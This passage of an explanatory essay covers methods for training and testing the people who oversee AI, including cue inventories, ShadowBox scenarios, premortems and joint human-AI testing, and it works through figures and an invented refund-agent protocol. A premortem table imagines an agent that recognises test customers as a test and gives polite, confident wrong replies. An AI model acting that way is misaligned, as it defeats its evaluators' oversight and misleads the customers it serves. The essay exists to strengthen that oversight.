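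6. **Make an inventory of cues.** The interviewer lists the cues along with the circumstances in which they mattered.

When asked how she knew something was wrong, a nurse may be able to say only "experience" but still remember what she saw just before she called the doctor. The researchers used such details to identify a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and created a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely.

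Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses were right, or whether the training led to earlier treatment. The blood tests are also an imperfect standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) note that a child can have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even when a bacterial culture finds nothing, and that many current indicators of sepsis predict it poorly. A nurse asked for a case where her experience mattered is also unlikely to choose a false alarm, so someone has to test the cues on new patients.

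An AI evaluation team could use the same method with a colleague who noticed that an agent had reached the right answer by the wrong route. Klein and MacGregor warn that years of service and rank don't always reflect skill, so the team should choose whom to interview by how many known errors each person has caught. Unlike the nurses' interviewers, the team could check the colleague's memory against the agent's log. They could then test each cue on other logs, some with errors and some without, and count the false alarms.

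### ShadowBox training

A trainee with a list of cues still has to learn when each one matters. ShadowBox training lets trainees compare their priorities with those of an expert panel, without the experts having to be present. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, credit the method to Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department.

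The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one she ranks a few options, which may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for, and writes down her reasons. She then sees how the expert panel ranked them and why, including any minority view, and writes down what the experts noticed that she had missed.

Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers. After a day of training, those who saw the expert panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel on the last scenario, compared with 73.6 for those who worked through the same scenarios without the answers. He did not take the officers' starting scores into account.

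Klein and Borders used ShadowBox to teach military personnel how to deal with civilians without antagonising them. In a trial with about 60 Marines, those who saw an expert panel's answers agreed with the panel's first choice 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their fourth, three hours later. Those who did not see the answers finished at 44%. In a second trial, 30 Army lieutenants did the training on tablets, taking an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%, but there was no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may simply have been easier.

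These gains are modest. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the Marines' improvement of 13 percentage points means they agreed with the panel on about one more decision in every two scenarios. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers agreed with the panel less at the end than at the start.

The choice of panel also affects what the scores mean. Klein and Borders recruited eight experts but dropped five because their answers did not fit the course's approach of gaining civilians' trust. This makes sense if the approach is right, but the scores then measure agreement with three people chosen because their answers fit it. They acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel relates to performance on the job.

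They also had a commercial interest. Borders worked for ShadowBox, the company that sells the training. The paper lists Klein under another company, MacroCognition, but his ResearchGate entry also names ShadowBox. ShadowBox's *Case Studies* page presents the results as improvements of 28% and 21%. These are relative figures (59 is 28% more than 46), and the page does not mention the excluded experts.

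A scenario for people who oversee AI could show an agent's log and stop before each action that needs approval. The writers could plant errors in the log so that trainees could compare their answers with the facts as well as with the panel's answers. This would be useful because the evaluators on the panel could all share a mistaken belief, for example about how a dishonest model writes.

### The premortem

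In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. Klein published the method in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It requires only enough knowledge of the plan to think of ways it could go wrong, not special intuition. People may also find it easier to raise doubts when the leader asks why the plan failed than when they have to object to a plan everyone else supports.

The evidence for the premortem is limited. The web page *The premortem* points out that Klein's article misdescribed the one study it cited. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 study found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but did not assess their quality.

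Later experiments are more informative. In one described on the page, 178 students assessed a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the real project.

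*Improving Planning* reports an experiment in which 52 Army cadets planned and carried out six field exercises in teams. They made fewer errors, fixated less and took no longer with a premortem than with the standard military method. In a second experiment, 72 people examined a plan using either a premortem or a worst-case exercise, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced. The benefit may therefore come from looking hard for failures, whatever method a team uses.

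*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) gives the most serious warning about the method. In four studies with 2,345 people, premortems lowered people's confidence about things like sports predictions and health goals, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did premortems also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did no more than others to improve their results. The participants were individuals considering their own goals, so a team with a shared plan may behave differently.

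Suppose six evaluators plan to give a customer-service agent 400 tasks and to recommend release if it makes no serious mistake. The leader first goes over the plan, then says: "It is six months after release. The agent passed our evaluation and has done serious damage. Why did we miss it?" Everyone writes reasons alone for a few minutes. The leader reads out one reason, then each person adds one in turn until they have recorded them all. MITRE's *Premortem*, a guide from a research organisation, recommends allowing at least an hour for a session. The team then changes the plan, as in these invented examples:

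| Reason for the failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The agent recognised our made-up customers as a test | Add tasks based on records of real requests, and compare the agent's behaviour |
| We accepted polite, confident replies that were wrong | Mix in replies with known errors, and count how many we catch |
| No task allowed the agent to issue refunds | Add tasks in which a wrong refund would be costly |
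| The maker updated the model after our tests | Repeat 50 of the tasks on the released version |

The last reason is the kind of outside cause that Gandhi's participants tended to give. To make it useful, the leader has to ask what the team could have done about it and assign someone to do it.

### The case for checklists, statistics and automated checks

A critic could argue that most of this training is a mistake. If a task offers no valid cues or feedback, training may make people more confident without making them more skilled. Algorithms do better than people when cues are weak, and in Anthropic's experiment, software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. On this view, an organisation should put its money into checks that don't depend on anyone's judgement.

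The rapid replacement of models strengthens this argument in one way. Algorithms also go out of date when conditions change, but a team can rerun an automated check on a thousand old cases in an afternoon and see whether it still works. A person may need months of feedback to learn that a familiar cue is no longer reliable.

Statistics can also replace an overall impression of how trustworthy a model is. Suppose a team examines 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

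But reviewers still have to recognise any failures in the outputs they check. If they notice only half of them, the same result rules out only failure rates above about 2%. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed about half of the largest errors and fewer of the smaller ones. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in the sample.

AI models can do some of this checking. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), several models and a human evaluator looked for errors in research papers on microbes and cancer. The human found four errors, and two of the models found one of them, a miscalculated percentage. Three models found errors the human had missed. Newer models would probably find more. When the models listed the limitations of the studies, their lists overlapped far more than the experts' did, so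 a second expert may add more than a second model.

A checklist can make a tired reviewer compare an agent's summary with its log every time. Kahneman favoured checklists most in low-validity settings, which here would include judging honesty and forecasting harm. But a checklist, like most software tests, covers only the failures that someone has already thought of. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), people still need to fix some bugs that depend on specialist knowledge or complex meaning. An organisation that relies on automated checks will therefore still need people who know the subject well enough to notice a new kind of failure and add it to the list.

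## How should people and AI be tested together?

Separate tests of an AI system and the people meant to catch its failures can't show how they will work together. A model's score is the share of cases it gets right by itself. It doesn't measure whether people will follow the model when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system advises someone on 1,000 cases, and its advice is right in 900 of them. The person succeeds in 95% of the cases where the advice is right, but in only 40% of those where it is wrong.

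| AI's advice | Cases | Person's success rate | Right answers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 89.5% | 895 | 105 |

Adding a person barely changes the average accuracy, which is 89.5% for the person and AI together and 90% for the AI alone. But 60 of the 105 joint mistakes come from a tenth of the cases. If these include the patients who are about to collapse, the average doesn't show how well the person and AI do on the cases that matter most.

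The average also depends on where people use the system. If a person working alone would get 85% of all cases right, the AI helps only when more than about 82% of its advice is right. At a new hospital where only 70% of the advice is right, joint accuracy would fall to 78.5%, assuming the person's success rates with right and wrong advice stayed the same.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety tests should measure the joint reliability of people and agents, because an agent that does poorly alone may still be safe to use if its errors and the person's are unrelated. In the example, the person would make 15 mistakes in the 100 cases where the AI was wrong if its advice had no influence on them, but they make 60. Testing people and the AI together is necessary to find out whether their errors are unrelated.

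### The nurse study

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested people and AI together in a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale that went up to 10. Better judgement meant higher ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and lower ratings for the others.

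The participants saw vital signs and laboratory results for every patient. They worked under four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages measure how far participants' ratings of concern shifted, relative to the gap between their ratings for emergencies and other cases without AI, not changes in accuracy. Suppose that, without AI, people gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients 3. A loss of 100% would then be a shift of four points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get a 3, the same rating people gave other patients without AI.

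The AI did badly on some cases that people handled easily by themselves, and many people misjudged those patients after seeing a misleading prediction. Adding annotations made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

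Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. Although the result looks like automation bias, they don't think participants made too little effort or chose to leave the decision to the AI. Their evidence is that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this would also be true of people who simply copied the AI.

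Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects people from bad advice. Participants also couldn't look at the patient in person. A hospital can't tell from these results whether such a tool would help overall, because that depends on how often its predictions are badly misleading.

### Testing with strong, mediocre and poor AI

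The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases that range from easy to very hard, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers examine each kind of case separately.

Testers also plot joint performance against difficulty. The graph can show whether a team gets gradually worse, which gives people some warning, or performs well up to a point and then suddenly collapses. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, testers can use such graphs to predict performance beyond the conditions they tested. This claim deserves caution, because the trend in easier cases might not reveal a sudden collapse in harder ones.

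Morey, Rayo and Woods advise against relying on fixes for each failure a test finds, because no test before release can find every failure and a fix may cause new ones. They would also use tests to learn how to help people notice an AI's failure and recover from it.

The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm, and most of the laboratory's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. It would be cheaper to ask people to rate an AI's answers without doing the job themselves. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 answers to prompts such as whether to engage an enemy ship. The answers scored well for plausibility but poorly for showing what they were based on. Raters agreed very little with one another, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Such ratings may identify answers that could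 mislead people, but they don't show whether anyone would act on those answers.

### Four aims and their costs

*Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies* (Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the benefits and drawbacks of 11 methodological decisions that testers must make. It takes the perspective of NDM and cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a single working system. The paper organises the decisions around four aims: tests should be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred.

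The table applies these aims to a hospital warning tool like the one in the nurse study. The examples and costs are inferences and do not come from the review.

| Aim | What testers might do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Test nurses and the tool together | Nurses' time is expensive, and a change to the tool may mean starting again |
| Naturalistic | Use experienced nurses on a busy shift | Every shift is different, so results are hard to compare |
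| Grounded | Base the cases and scoring on what happened to real patients | Records omit what nobody wrote down, and treatment changed some outcomes |
| Pattern-centred | Look for the kinds of case in which nurses and tool fail together | Each kind contains few cases, so chance can look like a pattern |

The aims can conflict. Observing a real shift is naturalistic, but if the tool makes no serious errors during it, testers learn nothing about how nurses respond to one. The nurse study deliberately included misleading predictions, but it tested nurses away from real patients. It makes sense to begin with staged cases and then observe fewer people in real use.

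*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on research tasks. It notes that these integrated tests require testers to recruit scarce experts, set rules for how people and AI interact, and run each comparison on matching tasks. But if testers already have scores for people alone, testing the AI alone takes very few extra resources.

Involving people only at the end can also be expensive. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) notes that testing with people traditionally happens late in development, when changes are difficult, and that testers often ignore the possibility that a person will overrule a correct machine.

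### Testing agents for military command

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such testing could justify.

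A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents. For example, testers assume that the system they tested is the one people will use, but an agent that stores memories may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it. Testers also assume that a sample of a system's behaviour can represent the whole. This assumption is weaker for an agent because it chooses its own sources and each step's result feeds into the next, so a small early difference can change everything that follows.

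Richard and colleagues recommend replacing broad claims, such as "this agent is safe for command," with narrower ones that testers can support. A narrower claim might cover only certain missions, or only limits that software enforces while the agent runs. Testers would judge the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behavior varies between runs. Their evidence would expire under stated conditions, and someone would be responsible for the uncertainty that remained. The decision to use the agent would have to be renewed as conditions changed.

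They develop ten such claims, but none about whether an operator can supervise the agent, because that would require experiments with people. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without first knowing how reliable the agent is. This is reasonable for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing, but testers don't have to wait. They can record an agent's work, establish which parts are wrong, and show the recording to operators. Without some test of this kind, the only basis for promising human oversight is that an operator is present.

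### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

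Two of the tasks, from a single study, show how the result can go either way:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. Across the experiments, combining the two produced a gain when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) and a loss when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options than when they created something.

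*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which left open whether newer systems had solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern with generative AI. Their update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the results don't show that the loss has grown.

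People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. However, Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign teams to divide the work, so other features of those experiments may explain the difference. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the models people use now.

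The way people consult an AI may matter too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and the weaker model got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's scores by 24 percentage points and the weaker model by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

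Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to earlier experiments in which 1,621 people received advice they could not discuss. People with AI did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong, as in the nurse study. Conversation may help people find an AI's mistakes, but the two datasets also involved different tasks and AI systems. An experiment that randomly assigned people to conversation or one-way advice on the same questions would test this better.

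In their results, skill at working alone and skill at working with AI had a correlation of up to 0.64, but the best people alone were not always the best with AI. An organisation that chooses overseers by how well they work alone may therefore miss some of the people who work best with AI.

### When the AI does better alone

If the AI is much better than people, adding a person may only make the results worse. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

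A physician who accepted every diagnosis from this system would also score 83% on the hard cases. To do better, she would have to correct more of its errors than she introduced. If she replaced a share *r* of its right diagnoses with wrong ones, and corrected a share *c* of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy would be

0.83 × (1 − *r*) + 0.17 × *c*

This is above 0.83 only if *c* is at least 4.9 times *r*. A physician who wrongly overruled 5% of the right diagnoses would therefore have to correct more than 24% of the wrong ones. That would be difficult for someone who solves 36% of such cases alone, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be the hardest. For cases like these, a hospital might well get more diagnoses right by following the AI than by letting a generalist overrule it.

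But the two scores do not show how well a physician would do with the system, or whether she would recognise the 17% of cases in which it was wrong. They also do not compare the system with the people who would normally take such cases. Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, reports the objection that hospitals give them to specialists or teams. The cases were simulations, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, they did not establish what would happen to patients. In a hospital, someone has to examine the patient and notice what to tell the AI, so even an AI that makes the diagnosis "alone" depends on people. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

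### A protocol for a joint test

In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Devorah Klein and colleagues (2022) recommend starting with the questions a test should answer, then designing the study, scenarios and measures. They also advise including unusual and difficult situations and combining several kinds of measure. The invented protocol below follows this order for a company whose AI customer-service agent proposes refunds that employees approve or reject.

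1. Write down the questions and the pass marks. The company might require that employees with the agent do at least as well as either alone, and that they reject 80% of wrong refunds above a certain amount.
2. Collect 300 closed requests for which specialists have established the right decision. Run the agent ten times on each. Call a request strong if the agent is right every time, poor if it is wrong every time, and mediocre otherwise.
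3. Choose 60 requests: 42 strong, 12 mediocre and 6 poor. Use recordings of the agent's work, so that everyone sees the same errors. For the mediocre requests, show a right proposal in half and a wrong one in the other half.
4. Randomly assign 80 employees to work with the agent or without it. Tell them that the agent can make mistakes, but not when.
5. Place some failures early and others near the end, when people are tired. Compare employees' decisions before, during and after each failure, an approach the National Academies committee considers promising. Someone who has just caught an error may start rejecting good proposals.
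6. Measure SA with SAGAT, including a freeze just after a wrong proposal appears. Ask whether the customer has already had a refund, why the agent thinks one is due, and what it will do next if the employee refuses. Leave out the freezes for half of each group, to see whether they change people's decisions.
7. Record the time each decision takes, and ask for ratings of confidence and workload.

With 40 people using the agent, the company gets 240 decisions on poor requests. If half are right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Twelve wrong proposals in 60 is more than employees would see in real use, so the test may make them unusually alert. A smaller group could do a longer session with only two wrong proposals.

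The company then weights the results by how common each kind of request is in real use:

| Kind of request | Share in real use | Employee alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 88% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| Mediocre | 8% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Poor | 4% | 75% | 0% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | 88.6% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

Employees with the agent have the best average, but on poor requests they do less than half as well as employees without it. The situation awareness answers can help explain why. If employees approved a second refund because they didn't know about the first, the company should display earlier refunds more clearly. If they knew and still approved it, the company could ask them to record their own decision before they see the agent's.

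The company could also divide the work. If the agent handled the strong requests alone and employees handled the rest without its advice, the average could reach 97.4%. This works only if the company can recognise the mediocre and poor requests before anyone knows the right answer, for example because most of them involve damaged goods.

An update to the model could change which requests the agent handles poorly. After each update, the company can cheaply rerun the agent on all 300 requests and bring the employees back if the agent has started to fail on different ones.
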